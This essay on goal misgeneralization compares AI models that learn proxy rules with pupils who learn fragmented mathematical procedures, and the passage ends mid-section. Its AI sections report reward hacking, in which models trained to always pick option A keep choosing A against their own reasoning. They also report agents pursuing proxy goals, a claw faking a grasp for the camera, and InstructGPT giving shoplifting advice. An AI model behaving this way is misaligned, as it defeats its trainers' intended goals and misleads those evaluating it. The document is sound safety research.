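# Fragmented procedures versus unified concepts as a source of goal misgeneralization

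## Goal misgeneralization and the terms needed to study it

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI model stays capable in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its trainers intended. It can happen even when the trainers gave correct feedback on every training example, so AI safety researchers treat it as a different problem from bad feedback.

A pupil who reads the equals sign as "write the answer here" always gets 8 + 4 = ? right, but gives 12 as the missing number in 8 + 4 = ? + 5. Language models can make a similar mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes language models trained on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct option was always A. On a later problem, one of these models worked out that the answer was 2, which was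 option D, but answered A.

A teacher might say that a pupil has procedures that work on familiar exercises but lacks the concept that ties them together. The same distinction might apply to models. A model might learn a behaviour as fragmented procedures, which are separate rules that each cover one kind of case, with no shared knowledge of why they work or when they apply. Or it might learn a unified concept, a single piece of knowledge or internal mechanism that produces the behaviour across many kinds of case. If the distinction holds up in neural networks, it might help predict when a model will pursue the intended goal (what the trainers wanted it to aim at, in training and beyond) in situations that training never covered.

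Whether a model has learned something unified is a separate question from whether it has learned what its trainers intended, as the option-A models show. "Always choose A" is about as unified as a rule can be, and it generalized well, but it was the wrong rule. Mishra and colleagues found that on 50 questions from subjects such as biology, logic and management, a small model called Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time after the lopsided training, against 27% after ordinary training. The sample is small, but the shift is large.

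### How training selects a rule

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that when a model makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve performance. Reinforcement learning measures performance with a reward, a number that the training process assigns to what the model does. Neither procedure, in its usual form, checks why an output was right.

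Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the problem in general terms in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Each setting of a model's weights gives a different function from inputs to outputs, and training searches for one that scores well on the training data. Misgeneralization becomes possible when two settings both score well on that data but behave differently on other inputs.

A finite set of examples always leaves room for this. Suppose the examples are the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). The rule y = 2x fits them. So does y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the added term is zero at all three points. At x = 4 the first rule gives 8 and the second gives 14. Multiplying the added term by any other number produces yet another rule that fits, so there are infinitely many. (Philosophers know the difficulty from Saul Kripke's "quus", an invented operation that matches addition on every sum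 anyone has so far worked out.)

Developers test models on examples kept back from training, but these usually come from the same source as the training examples. Such examples are *in-distribution*, meaning that they are new to the model but resemble its training examples. *Out-of-distribution* examples differ from the training examples in some systematic way, as when Mishra and colleagues shuffled the options. Developers can infer little about out-of-distribution performance from good in-distribution scores. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that this is true by definition, because training estimates its objective from in-distribution examples, so the objective does not determine out-of-distribution performance.

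D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out, in-distribution data. To detect this, they varied choices that should not matter, such as the *random seed*, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, including the starting weights. Two runs can be identical except for their seeds. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, they found that models with matching ordinary test scores performed differently on tests designed to probe them harder.

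Models trained with the same data and settings can generalize very differently depending on their random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that handled them badly. The result of a single run may therefore depend as much on the seed as on the method.

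When several rules fit the training data equally well, which one a model learns depends on chance and on its *inductive biases*, the tendencies of its design and training algorithm to favour some solutions over others. These biases are hard to determine in advance. After the option-A training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time on shuffled mathematics problems, and its accuracy was 26%, about the same as guessing. Larger models in the same family mostly kept solving the problems, even though they were trained with the same reward.

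A model's earlier training also matters, because developers train large models in stages. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Mishra and colleagues used it to teach models the option-A habit, then tried to remove the habit with 200 more training steps on questions with shuffled options. Some models recovered, but two of the three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on roughly 84% of the questions from other subjects.

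### Two definitions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) defines goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning and gives the field's best-known example, a video-game agent that ran past the coin it was supposed to collect. Trainers reward an agent according to a function R, the intended objective, and then some aspect of the environment changes. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different function, R′, its behavioural objective.

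"Appearing to optimize" needs a test, and theirs compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did:

A(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) · a(R), summed over possible reward functions R

D(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) · b(d), summed over possible devices d

A(τ) is the probability of the trajectory τ if an agent with some goal produced it, averaged over goals R and weighted by each goal's prior plausibility, a(R). D(τ) is the probability of τ if a "device" produced it, meaning a policy that follows fixed dispositions and optimizes nothing. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if A(τ) exceeds D(τ) on average in the new environment and its reward there is low. We can also guess which goal the policy has, because the plausibility of R after observing τ is proportional to P(τ | R) · a(R).

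The result depends on the starting plausibilities, which somebody has to choose. Langosco and colleagues computed the two sums in a simple gridworld, but for their video-game agents they hypothesized a goal from behaviour. The definition makes goal-directedness precise but sets no threshold for "low reward", as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system, with or without rewards. They call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief fine-tuning, would get it to do the task well there. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended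 one. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the model could have achieved the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues' earlier definition lacks this requirement, so the two can classify the same case differently. Suppose a robot was rewarded in training for fetching red cups, and it skilfully fetches blue ones in a new kitchen, where its camera cannot register colour under the lights. Langosco and colleagues' definition seems to count this as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability. The later definition looks closer to what worries people, though it depends on a notion of "quick" tuning that Shah and colleagues describe as provisional.

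Language models that write out their reasoning offer some direct evidence on this point. In the option-A experiment, the model Qwen2.5-3B often reasoned its way to the right answer and then selected the wrong option. This happened in 19% of test items according to a strict check of the numbers, and in 66% according to a second language model acting as judge. The two estimates differ widely, but both were close to zero after ordinary training (0% and 6%), so at least part of the model's mathematical ability had survived the change in what it selected.

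*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent formal treatment, using idealized agents that act optimally. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is optimal for both in every training situation. In such an environment, a training method that is indifferent among all agents that perform optimally in training may produce one that pursues the wrong goal, even if that goal diverges badly from the right one elsewhere. The paper's example is a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict either correctness or what the engineer would say, and the two differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The proof shows that this failure is possible but does not estimate its probability. Real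 training methods have inductive biases, so they are unlikely to be indifferent in the way the theorem assumes.

### Incompetence, wrong goals and bad rewards

Shah and colleagues describe an experiment that separates the main kinds of failure. An agent in a simulated three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. It is rewarded for each correct sphere and penalized for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot that knows the order is often present, and the agent learns to follow the bot.

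When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This is a *capability failure*, in which the model acts incompetently in a new situation, so its behaviour serves no goal well. When they instead replaced the partner with one that always went in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its past reward. This is goal misgeneralization, and the agent did worse than if it had stood still.

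The reward was sound because it depended only on visiting the spheres in the right order. If the trainers had rewarded the agent for staying close to its partner, the same behaviour would have pointed to a badly specified reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a real case of a badly specified reward. Human supervisors meant to reward a system for grasping a ball with a claw, but they also rewarded it for holding the claw between the ball and the camera, where it appeared to be grasping the ball, and the system learned to do that instead.

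Outside such simple settings, it can be hard to tell a wrong goal from a bad reward. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that its fine-tuning included few harmful requests, so that "give an informative answer" fitted nearly all of the training examples. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

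In the sphere experiment, following the partner was a *proxy*, a feature or rule that agrees with the intended goal in training but can diverge from it later. (*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) instead uses the word for the training objective itself.) Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires both such a proxy and training varied enough to produce robust skills. Because both conditions are common, they focus mainly on whether the proxy is easier to learn than the intended goal, which may happen because it relies on simpler features or provides more frequent feedback. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced people who care more about food and love than about their number of descendants.

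Whether a failure comes from incompetence or a wrong goal also affects which remedies make sense. Ngo and colleagues explain why using an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that scores the outcomes. Better predictions should reduce capability failures, but if the scoring part has the wrong goal, they also make the agent more effective at reaching it. Paul Christiano drew a similar distinction in 2018, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that he called the two kinds of failure "benign" and "malign".

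### Looking inside the model

Shah and colleagues concede that their account predicts only that more than one goal is possible, not which one a given training run will produce. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) treat the open problem as predicting, from an agent's training history, what it will pursue in new environments.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that when two networks perform equally well in training but generalize differently, they do so because they compute their outputs differently. It is a position paper, and it notes that the link between internal structure and generalization still lacks a mathematical account. Testing the idea requires examining the internals of particular models, and most of the relevant work concerns one design.

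The *transformer* is the design behind most current language models. It breaks its input into small pieces and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the sequence. Each layer reads these lists and adds its results to them. An *attention head* is a component of a layer that moves information from some positions to others, giving each source position a weight. In an addition problem, for instance, a head could bring the two digits of a column to the position where the model writes their sum.

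Researchers often study what a head does through *ablation*, which means removing or neutralizing a component to see what changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual forms, which replace the component's output with zero, its average value, or its value on an altered input, and then measure how far the model's performance drops. A large drop shows that the behaviour relied on the missing component, but a small drop is harder to interpret because models often have redundant routes to the same output, and another component may produce it when the first is gone. Barez and colleagues estimate that even the sets of components researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour typically account for only 60 to 80% of its variation. Researchers also use "ablation" for leaving out one step of a training method to see whether the result depended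 on it.

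## Procedures and concepts in students who learn mathematics

When a pupil gets a sum right, education researchers want to know what the pupil has learned beyond a method that works on that sum. They usually distinguish *procedural knowledge*, which is knowing the steps that solve a problem, from *conceptual knowledge*, which is knowing the principles that explain why those steps work and when to use them. Many teachers and policymakers believe that concepts carry over to unfamiliar problems and that procedures on their own do not. Experiments on the equals sign support this belief well, but the evidence elsewhere is patchier, partly because researchers have struggled to measure the two kinds of knowledge separately.

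### Types of knowledge and their quality

The best-known definitions of conceptual and procedural knowledge come from a 1986 chapter by James Hiebert and Patricia Lefevre. They describe conceptual knowledge as rich in relationships, a web in which the links matter as much as the facts they join. A pupil adds to this web by noticing, for example, that lining up the decimal points in 2.5 + 0.31 serves the same purpose as lining up the right-hand digits in 25 + 31, which is to add digits with the same place value. Procedural knowledge consists of knowing the symbols and conventions of written mathematics, and knowing rules that a pupil carries out in a fixed order.

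Ten years earlier, the British psychologist Richard Skemp had made a similar distinction, using terms he credited to Stieg Mellin-Olsen. *Relational understanding* is knowing both what to do and why, while *instrumental understanding* is having a rule and being able to use it. Skemp described a teacher who suspected that his class did not understand area, so he asked them for the area of a field measuring 20 centimetres by 15 yards. The pupils answered 300 square centimetres. When he asked why not square yards, they replied that area is always in square centimetres.

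Skemp compared the two kinds of understanding to two ways of knowing a town. A visitor who has memorized the route from the station to the hotel is lost after one wrong turn, while someone with a mental map of the town can work out a route between any two places. But he conceded that instrumental learning is often easier and produces right answers sooner. A teacher who looks only at answers may therefore prefer it, and any training process that scores only outputs may favor it for the same reason.

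Jon Star objected in 2005 that the usual definitions conflate the type of knowledge with its quality. They define conceptual knowledge as well connected and treat procedural knowledge as a list of steps by default, which leaves no way to describe a pupil who knows procedures deeply. Such pupils do exist. Given an equation such as 3(x + 1) = 15, one pupil always multiplies out the bracket because the class practised that method. Another sees that dividing both sides by 3 is quicker here but would be awkward if the 15 were a 16. The second pupil's knowledge is procedural, but it is flexible and well connected. Conversely, a pupil may be able to recite that the two sides of an equation are equal but be unable to use that fact.

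Researchers have largely accepted Star's objection. *Not a One-Way Street* (Rittle-Johnson, Schneider and Star, 2015) reports some consensus that conceptual and procedural knowledge should be defined by type. Under that definition, a pupil can have conceptual knowledge without being able to put it into words. Procedural knowledge usually grows through practice, so it tends to stay tied to the kinds of problem practised.

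Fragmented and unified learning differ in quality, in Star's sense, and both procedures and concepts can be learned either way. A student could know a procedure in a unified way, with a good sense of when it applies, or know several concepts without connecting them. Education research is still the natural place to look for evidence about fragmentation, because most of its striking examples involve students whose procedures are also badly connected. But a result about "concepts" or "procedures" is evidence about fragmentation only when the researchers tested how widely students could apply what they knew.

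### Wrong rules that give right answers

In 1973 Stanley Erlwanger published interviews with Benny, a twelve-year-old at an American school where pupils worked through mathematics booklets on their own and moved on when they scored 80% on a test. Benny was progressing faster than most. Erlwanger found that he converted fractions to decimals by adding the numerator and denominator and inserting a decimal point, so 2/10 became 1.2 and 5/10 became 1.5. Benny accepted that 4/11 and 11/4 were therefore both 1.5. He gave 0.3 + 0.4 as 0.07 because each number had one digit after the point, so he thought the answer needed two. That rule works for multiplication, and Benny used it to correctly give 0.7 × 0.5 as 0.35.

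Benny, a pupil, told Erlwanger that fractions had a hundred different kinds of rules, an unusually frank description of fragmented procedures. The answer key listed only one form of each answer, so 2/4 could be marked wrong where the key had 1/2, and Benny had come to see mathematics as trying to match whatever the key contained. His teachers had little reason to ask him about this because his test scores were good.

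In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton published an analysis of written subtraction by more than a thousand schoolchildren and found behaviour similar to Benny's. Many errors that looked careless came from a wrong rule that the child applied consistently. Brown and Burton called such a rule a *bug*. One common bug is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column. This gives the right answer for 58 − 23, which is 35, but gives 36 for 52 − 28, where the correct answer is 24.

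Another bug appears only when a child has to borrow from a zero. In 103 − 45, the child needs ten more units, so they change the 0 in the tens column to 9 but don't take 1 from the hundreds column. They get 158, which is larger than 103. The same child gets 143 − 65 right because it has no zero to borrow from, and would get every answer right on a worksheet without zeros.

Brown and Kurt VanLehn explained such errors in 1980 with repair theory. A child who has learned part of a procedure follows it until reaching a step they cannot do. The child then improvises a local patch, such as skipping the step or replacing it with a familiar one, and continues. Each combination of gap and patch produces a particular bug, so the theory can predict errors that nobody has yet observed. VanLehn also found that some children switched from one bug to another within a short time, which is more consistent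 with improvised patches than with a settled false belief. The patch concerns only digits and columns, whereas a child who thought of 103 as a quantity would notice that taking something away from it cannot leave 158.

The equals sign is the simplest case, because one change in a problem's layout shows which rule a pupil is using. *Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge of Mathematics* (Rittle-Johnson and Alibali, 1999) reports that most American pupils in third to fifth grade, roughly eight to eleven years old, cannot solve 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __. They add either all the numbers or only those before the equals sign. Both rules give the right answer on ordinary sums such as 3 + 4 + 5 = __.

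| Rule | 3 + 4 + 5 = __ | 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __ | 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add everything | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Add up to the equals sign | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Cross out the number that appears on both sides, add the rest | does not apply | 9 | does not apply |
| Make the two sides equal | 12 | 9 | 6 |

Only the last rule is right in all three columns. A teacher could not work out which rule a pupil was using from exercises like the one in the first column, however many the pupil completed. Similarly, if the correct answer is always option A, an evaluator cannot distinguish a model that solves the problem from one that just chooses A. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali suspect that children misread the equals sign because they practice on thousands of problems where it comes just before the answer and very few where it appears anywhere else.

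Some wrong rules are general principles rather than fragments. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali asked children whether certain equations made sense, and 62% of those who accepted 7 + 2 = 2 + 7 also accepted 5 − 3 = 3 − 5. These children had apparently learned from addition that order does not matter, and wrongly applied that principle to subtraction.

### Teaching the concept or teaching a rule

Rittle-Johnson and Alibali used the equals-sign problem to test the effect of each kind of lesson. They recruited fourth and fifth graders from two suburban church schools near Pittsburgh and kept 86, with a mean age of ten years and two months. A few days before the experiment, the children's teachers gave them two problems of the form a + b + c = a + __. Twenty-seven children solved at least one and 59 solved neither. The researchers randomly assigned the 59 to a lesson on the concept, a lesson on a procedure,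 or no lesson. Eleven of the children due for a lesson then solved the last of four warm-up problems, so they received no lesson. That left 17 children in the concept group, 15 in the procedure group and 16 in the control group. The comparison between the two lessons therefore includes only 32 of the 86 children.

Each lesson took a few minutes. In the concept group, the experimenter pointed at a problem and explained that the amount before the equals sign has to be the same as the amount after it. She gave no method or answers. In the procedure group, the experimenter taught the third rule in the table above: because there is a 3 here and a 3 there, just add the other two numbers. After the lesson the children tried a new problem without being told whether they were right, heard the lesson again and tried another. They then solved four more problems of the same form.

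The next day, every child solved ten *transfer* problems, which required them to apply what they had learned to types of problem the lesson had not covered. Some problems had the blank just after the equals sign, some used multiplication instead of addition, and some had no number that appeared on both sides. The children also retook two tests of the concept that they had first taken before the lesson. One had seven questions, such as what the equals sign means. In the other, the children rated six methods, three right and three wrong, that pupils at another school had supposedly used. They scored well if they rated the right methods as smarter than the wrong ones.

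| | Concept lesson | Procedure lesson | No lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children in the group | 17 | 15 | 16 |
| Used a correct method straight after the lesson | 82% | 93% | not tested |
| Transfer problems solved, out of 10 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Improved on the questions about the concept | 76% | 53% | 38% |
| Improved at rating other pupils' methods | 71% | 53% | 31% |

Immediately after the lesson, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many problems they solved, though the procedure group did slightly better at using a correct method. The children in the concept group had to invent their own methods. Most worked out the total on the left and then asked what they had to add on the right to match it, while others discovered the rule that the procedure group had been taught. A teacher who tested only problems of the practised type would have had no reason to prefer either lesson.

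The gap appeared on the transfer problems. Part of it arose because the rule works only when the same number appears on both sides, and four of the ten transfer problems had no such number. But a child who used the rule wherever it fitted could still have scored 6, and the average was 1.7. Fewer than 5% of the children's attempts were faulty adaptations of the rule. Mostly they went back to adding all the numbers or switched to another common wrong rule. They had learned a rule for one problem layout and still relied on their old interpretation of the equals sign for the others.

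Four children in the concept group discovered for themselves the rule that the experimenter had taught to other children, and used only that rule straight after their lesson. They later solved five transfer problems on average, while the 14 children who had learned the rule from the experimenter averaged fewer than two. If this difference held up, it would be the clearest evidence in the experiment, because the children used the same visible procedure and differed only in the understanding behind it. With only four children in one group, the difference is not statistically significant (p = .14), so it is only suggestive.

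The control group, which averaged 2.7, probably outscored the procedure group by chance. Four control children solved all ten transfer problems, while the other twelve averaged 0.25. The control children had done no warm-up problems, so the researchers could not remove those who could already solve them, as they had removed eleven from the other groups. Without those four, children who had a lesson did better than children who had none, and those taught the concept still did much better than those taught the procedure.

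Rittle-Johnson and Alibali conclude that both lessons improved children's understanding of the concept. This seems right for the seven questions, since children who had either lesson improved more than the control group, and the gap between the two lessons was not significant. The conclusion is doubtful for the rating test, because the procedure group's scores rose only when the test included the method they had just learned, which they now rated as smart. When the researchers left that method out, the procedure group's score fell by 0.26 on a scale from −2 to +2, while the concept group's rose by 0.54.

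The one sentence about equal amounts may have helped so much because it changed how children read an equation. One question tested whether they took in an equation's structure correctly. Among children who had failed it before the lesson, 58% of the concept group (seven of twelve) passed it afterwards, against 30% (three of ten) in each of the other groups. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that the concept lesson did change how children read the equation. A child who reads 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __ as an untidy ordinary sum will never think to apply a new rule to it, however well they have learned the rule.

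A sceptic could object that the concept lesson also taught a procedure. Telling children that the numbers after the sign must add up to the same amount as those before it comes close to telling them what to do. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali admit this possibility, and add that a more abstract lesson might not have worked. The sceptic could also object that the rule they taught was unusually narrow, but they cite a 1991 experiment by Michelle Perry, who taught a broader rule (add the left side, then subtract the number on the right) and still found poor transfer. Surprisingly, Perry also found that children who were taught both the concept and a rule transferred no better than children taught only the rule, and worse than those taught only the concept. Giving children a ready-made method may have removed their reason to think about the principle.

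Both the children who solved the problems and those who didn't could have a partial understanding of the concept, and a partial understanding could be enough to get the answer. Among the 27 who could already solve such problems at the outset, only 30% could define the equals sign properly and only 33% could identify the two sides of an equation.

### Tests of understanding that disagree

In that experiment, the transfer scores are more convincing than the scores on the concept tests. Conceptual knowledge is generally hard to test. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues say that a task can test it only if the task is fairly unfamiliar, so that pupils have to derive an answer from principles instead of running a method they know. The same question can thus test understanding in one pupil and memory in another, and a researcher who does not know what a pupil has seen before cannot be sure which it tested.

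Schneider and Stern (2010), in *The Developmental Relations Between Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge*, point out that a pupil's score on a test meant to measure concepts can depend on what the pupil understands, on chance, on skills the test demands (such as explaining things in words), or on procedures the pupil knows. One test cannot separate these influences, but several different tests of the same knowledge might, if their scores all rose and fell together.

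They chose eight tests from published research and adapted them to decimal fractions such as 0.49. In the four tests meant to measure concepts, children rated other people's strategies, matched decimals to pie charts, picked the larger of two decimals, and wrote explanations. The four tests meant to measure procedures all involved placing decimals on a number line. These tests measured children's accuracy, their speed, how much faster they were in the practised direction than in reverse, and how far their accuracy fell when they had to count names on a recording at the same time.

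In the first study, 84 Berlin fifth graders received a lesson on what decimals mean, practice at placing them on a number line, or an unrelated task about elephants. If the tests were sound, the lesson on meaning should have raised all four concept scores, and the practice should have raised all four procedure scores. Only two of the eight scores changed as predicted, those for written explanations and for accuracy on the number line. A researcher who used only two of the tests could have reported that the lessons worked or that they did nothing, depending on which two they chose.

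The second study followed 205 children, who took all eight tests on two consecutive days and again about four months later. In between they played a computer game in which they caught monsters hidden on a number line. Schneider and Stern looked for a common factor behind each set of four tests, and the factors they found accounted for only 14 to 49% of the variation in the scores. On the second day, speed even pointed the wrong way: the slower children knew more, because those who did not know how to solve the problems were clicking at random. The factor for concepts and the factor for procedures correlated at .93 or higher, so the data could not show whether there were two kinds of knowledge or one. (Schneider and Stern warn that poor tests may have inflated this figure.)

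Schneider and Stern then paired each concept test with each procedure test, 16 pairs in all, and asked which kind of knowledge predicted later gains in the other. Researchers have defended four answers: concepts come first, procedures come first, each improves the other, or the two develop independently. Each answer was supported by at least one pair, even though all the data came from the same children on the same two days. When Schneider and Stern measured concepts by the rating of strategies and procedures by accuracy, procedures on the first day predicted concepts on the second with a weight of .23, while the weight in the other direction was .06. When they used the pie charts in place of the ratings, both weights were .21. With the comparison of decimals and the speed test, both were close to zero.

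These results weaken the conceptual half of the equals-sign experiment, which also relied on asking children to rate strategies. They weaken the transfer result less, because solving new problems is the outcome people care about rather than a proxy for something hidden. But they make it harder to say that the concept lesson worked *because* it gave children more conceptual knowledge.

One explanation Schneider and Stern offer is that the tests may have disagreed partly because the children's knowledge was fragmented and each test measured a different piece of it. Children pick up facts about decimals from shops, books, lessons and friends, and they often fail to see how these facts connect. A child may know that the digits after the point stand for tenths and hundredths and yet not use this to decide which of two decimals is larger. If this explanation is right, researchers should expect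 both concepts and procedures to be fragmented in some people and integrated in others. Schneider and Stern did not test it, and poor measurement would explain their data equally well.

Others have tried to avoid the problem by not using fixed tests. The Nuffield Foundation's *Measuring conceptual understanding in mathematics* describes a project based on *comparative judgement*, in which judges compare two pieces of open-ended pupil work and decide which is better. The judges use no mark scheme, and a statistical model turns many of these decisions into a scale. The method suits work that no answer key could cover, but it still relies on experts to recognize understanding, which may favor pupils who write fluently.

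### Each kind of knowledge feeds the other

Practice with procedures can improve students' understanding of concepts. For this reason, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues, after reviewing the evidence, rejected the view that learning concepts improves skill with procedures but not the reverse. If concepts were the only source of flexible skill, teachers should teach them first and leave procedures until later, which is roughly the position the main American association of mathematics teachers took in 2014.

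In an experiment that Katherine Canobi published in 2009, two groups of primary-school children solved packets of arithmetic problems for ten minutes on nine occasions. One group had the problems in an order that brought out the principles connecting them, such as 6 + 3 just before 3 + 6. The other had the same problems in random order. A third group did something unrelated to mathematics. The ordered practice improved both skill and understanding, while the random practice improved skill a little but did not improve understanding. The ordered group was not taught any concepts, but the order of the problems made the concepts easier to notice.

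Studies that follow children over time mostly agree. Schneider, Rittle-Johnson and Star's *Relations Among Conceptual Knowledge, Procedural Knowledge, and Procedural Flexibility* tested whether early conceptual knowledge predicted later procedural knowledge, and the reverse, in two groups of pupils learning to solve equations. According to the 2015 review, each predicted the other about equally well. Procedural flexibility is the ability to choose among methods, which is close to what Star meant by deep procedural knowledge.

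Dlugosch (2023), in *Knowledge Acquisition and Transfer*, combined 34 such studies, with 7,253 participants in total. The analysis estimated how well children's conceptual scores predicted their later procedural scores, after adjusting for their earlier procedural scores, and did the same in the other direction. Early concepts predicted later procedures with a standardized weight of .270 (95% CI .221 to .318), and early procedures predicted later concepts with a weight of .220 (95% CI .172 to .268). The confidence intervals overlap, so there is little reason to think that one direction is stronger. Dlugosch found no reliable differences by age, school level, area of mathematics or whether the children had received special teaching, but several of those comparisons had statistical problems and cannot rule differences out.

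Averaging over many studies does not remove a fault that most of their tests share. If tests of concepts and tests of procedures were both rough measures of one underlying ability, each would predict the other over time about equally strongly, even if neither kind of knowledge caused the other. Dlugosch acknowledges that most of the studies used tests that cannot cleanly separate the two kinds of knowledge, and calls for more randomized experiments. For now, the evidence for causation comes from a few small ones, such as Canobi's and the equals-sign study, and their results do suggest causation in both directions.

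There is even less evidence about the best order of teaching. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found no study that compared concepts-then-procedures with procedures-then-concepts. The closest was a classroom experiment on decimals in which all the sixth graders took the same six computer lessons, but some took all the concept lessons first while others alternated between concepts and procedures. The alternating group understood the concepts equally well and was better at the procedures. This seems to conflict with Perry's finding that adding a rule to a short lesson on the concept did harm, and nobody yet knows whether the length of the teaching, the topic or something else explains the difference.

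### Concept-oriented teaching in 47 countries

The equals-sign experiment lasted two days. In ordinary schools, months can pass between learning and use, and no experimenter controls the lesson. In *Teaching for near transfer* (2025), Jerrim, Lopez-Agudo and colleagues looked for the same benefit in an international test of 280,083 pupils aged nine and ten, taught by 16,050 teachers in 47 countries.

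They were testing *schema theory*, an account of how concepts might produce transfer. According to the theory, pupils store related facts and methods together in a mental network called a schema. Meeting the same idea in different settings strips away irrelevant details, so a pupil asked how far it is around a football pitch recognizes a question about the perimeter of a rectangle. Teachers can help by connecting new material to old, letting pupils attempt problems before explaining them, asking for explanations, and comparing cases. Each of these methods has improved transfer in laboratory studies.

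The international test had 171 mathematics questions, and each pupil answered about a dozen. Experts in each country had recorded which questions their national curriculum covered, so Jerrim and colleagues could score pupils separately on familiar and unfamiliar material. Teachers also reported in a questionnaire how often they did five things: link lessons to what pupils already knew, let pupils choose their own methods, ask them to explain answers, relate lessons to daily life, and set them new problems to solve on their own. The researchers combined the five answers into one scale.

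Pupils whose teachers were one standard deviation higher on the scale scored 0.73 percentage points better on the unfamiliar questions. After the researchers allowed for differences in the pupils, teachers and classes, the advantage was 0.40 points. Both figures are statistically significant, which is easy to achieve with 280,083 pupils, but very small. When the researchers also allowed for how well pupils did on the familiar questions, the advantage fell to 0.006 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. It also did not appear among pupils who had mastered the familiar material, where one might most expect it.

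If teaching concepts well improves pupils' performance on all questions, including familiar ones, then that last adjustment, which holds familiar scores constant, removes part of the benefit. The 0.006 shows that these practices gave pupils no advantage on unfamiliar questions beyond what one would expect from their performance on familiar ones. This is the right comparison for the claim that concepts produce transfer, since that claim is about performance on unfamiliar questions and not about being good at mathematics in general. The 0.40 is the relevant figure for whether the teaching helped overall, and it is not very encouraging.

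Linking new content to prior knowledge did slightly better than the other teaching practices. Pupils whose teachers said they did this in almost every lesson scored 0.82 points higher on unfamiliar questions than pupils whose teachers said they rarely did, even after all the adjustments. The difference may well be due to chance, since it is one significant result among ten comparisons of this kind and it disappeared in the seven countries whose curricula left out the most questions.

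The study's main weakness is that it relies on teachers' descriptions of their own teaching. For each of the five practices, 40 to 80% of teachers said they used it in every or nearly every lesson. When so many choose the top answer, the scale can hardly distinguish a teacher who asks searching questions from one who says "explain your answer" and moves on. Such errors usually push an estimated association towards zero, so the study could have missed a real benefit. Jerrim and colleagues recommend that experts watch and code videotaped lessons instead. The data also come from a single point in time, so they cannot establish cause and effect, and they cover only one age group.

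The delay between lesson and test may also matter. Jerrim and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the benefit of comparing cases depends strongly on this delay, and their own pupils may have had the relevant lessons months before the test. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali tested children the next day, so we can't tell from their result whether the children still read the equals sign correctly at the end of term.

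The two studies also differ in what counts as an unfamiliar problem. In the equals-sign experiment, every transfer problem depended on the idea taught in the lesson, that the two sides must balance. Questions on the international test need not depend on anything pupils have been taught. One asks them to read values off a simple line graph, which was not in the curriculum in 15 of the 47 countries. A child who has never met a line graph may be missing a concept that even a well-explained lesson on numbers would not have supplied.

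## What the distinction would mean inside a trained model

Education researchers have to infer what a pupil knows from the pupil's answers. Besides studying a model's answers, neural network researchers can disable parts of the model, or retrain copies of it and compare them. They can therefore investigate more precisely whether its knowledge is fragmented or unified, if they can define those terms for a network.

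### Two ways to compute the same answers

The notation below is not standard in the field, and its only purpose is clarity. Let x be an input, such as a sum, an email or a maze. A fragmented learner first sorts x into a kind of case, c(x), and then applies the rule it has learned for that kind:

h(x) = h_c(x)(x)

A unified learner applies one function to every input, like a pupil who always makes the two sides of an equation equal. A fragmented learner uses different procedures for different inputs, like a pupil who crosses out the repeated number when an equation has one and otherwise adds all the numbers.

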